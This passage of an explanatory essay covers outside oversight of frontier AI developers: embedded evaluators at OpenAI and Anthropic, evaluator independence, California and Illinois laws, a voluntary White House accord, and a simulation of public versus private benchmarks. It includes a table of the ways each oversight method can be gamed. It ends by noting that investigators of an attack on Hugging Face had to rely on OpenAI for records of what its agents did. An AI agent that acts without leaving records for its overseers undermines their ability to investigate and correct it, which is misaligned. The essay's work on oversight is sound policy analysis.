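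In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Transluce, has six weeks on site to examine the company's tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme does not meet the chief executive's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than promised.

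An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid offending that company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has traditionally relied on donations and has not charged AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a commercial consultancy that presumably charges for its work.

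Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Examiners of America's national banks work for a public agency funded by compulsory fees and have a legal right to see the banks' records, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. A security consultant also argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are very few, because keeping up with the company's documents could take most of their time.

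Employees are another source of information, but AI companies fear that secrets will reach their rivals. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. The dismissed researchers dispute its account and say they had been warning about designs that would be harder to understand or control. Whoever is right, pilots have a clearer way to report dangers, because they can go through an agency that is neither their employer nor their regulator.

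### State laws and the White House accord

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious risks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect the same month as SB 53, lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator.

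Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, which prevents companies from refusing them but does not by itself make the auditors independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

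The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Six companies signed the accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling it. A company that broke its promise might lose its reputation but would face no penalty under the accord. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute is helping to develop best practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements.

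### A simulation of the evaluation market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market, because researchers cannot observe what the same market would do under two different evaluation policies. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Evaluation scores influence which company customers choose, but customers' satisfaction depends on the models' true abilities, which no participant can see.

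In a comparison of public and private benchmarks, making all 13 private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on ten but widened it on three, including clinical and legal reasoning. The private versions weighted the abilities they tested differently. For example, a public medical test might weight knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, while a private one weights them equally. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning would then get 60.5 on the public test and 65 on the private one, with no change in its medical ability.

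When the tests were private but kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The pattern therefore comes from what the private tests measured rather than from secrecy. It also depends heavily on weights the researchers chose, and they present it as a hypothesis to check on real leaderboards. An auditor who replaces a public test with a private one should make sure the private test measures the same thing.

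The simulation provides little evidence about audits. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. Dave and colleagues suggest studying whether audits make companies keep their safety promises, but have not done so.

### Comparing the methods

Each method leaves different decisions to experts and gives companies different ways to influence the result:

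| Method | Main opportunity for gaming | Cost | Speed | Main expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type certification | Understating a hazard | Very high, mostly paid by the maker | Often five to nine years for a new airliner | How serious each failure would be |
| Safety case | Choosing only favourable evidence | High, paid by the developer or operator | Months or years | Whether the argument is convincing |
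| Incident reporting | Staying silent | Low per report | Days to submit a report | Which reports reveal a wider danger |
| Accident investigation | Withholding records | High per accident, usually paid by the public | Often a year or more | What caused the accident |
| Audit or embedded evaluation | Restricting what the auditor sees | Depends mainly on staff time | Weeks for a pilot, or continuous | What to examine and how serious it is |

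A benchmark is usually cheaper and faster than certification or a safety case. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of the HELM benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised processors for the open ones. That is still small compared with years of work by certification engineers. Every model in a benchmark also answers the same questions, whereas two reviewers can disagree about the same safety case.

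Certification, safety cases, investigations and audits are slower than leaderboards, but they are harder to game by tuning a product to known questions, because a reviewer can ask new ones. They are more vulnerable to a company that controls the information or employs the reviewer. Using several of these methods helps if they do not all rely on the same company's claims. For example, an incident report can expose a hazard that the maker underrated, which helps if someone has the power to reopen the certificate.

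If certifying an AI model took as long as certifying an airliner, the company would have replaced the model long before the review finished. Reviewers can reuse the parts of a safety case that cover unchanged equipment, but they must recheck any claim that depends on the model's behaviour. Investigation is even less developed. An air accident investigator can demand the flight recorder, but after the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI for records of what its agents had done.
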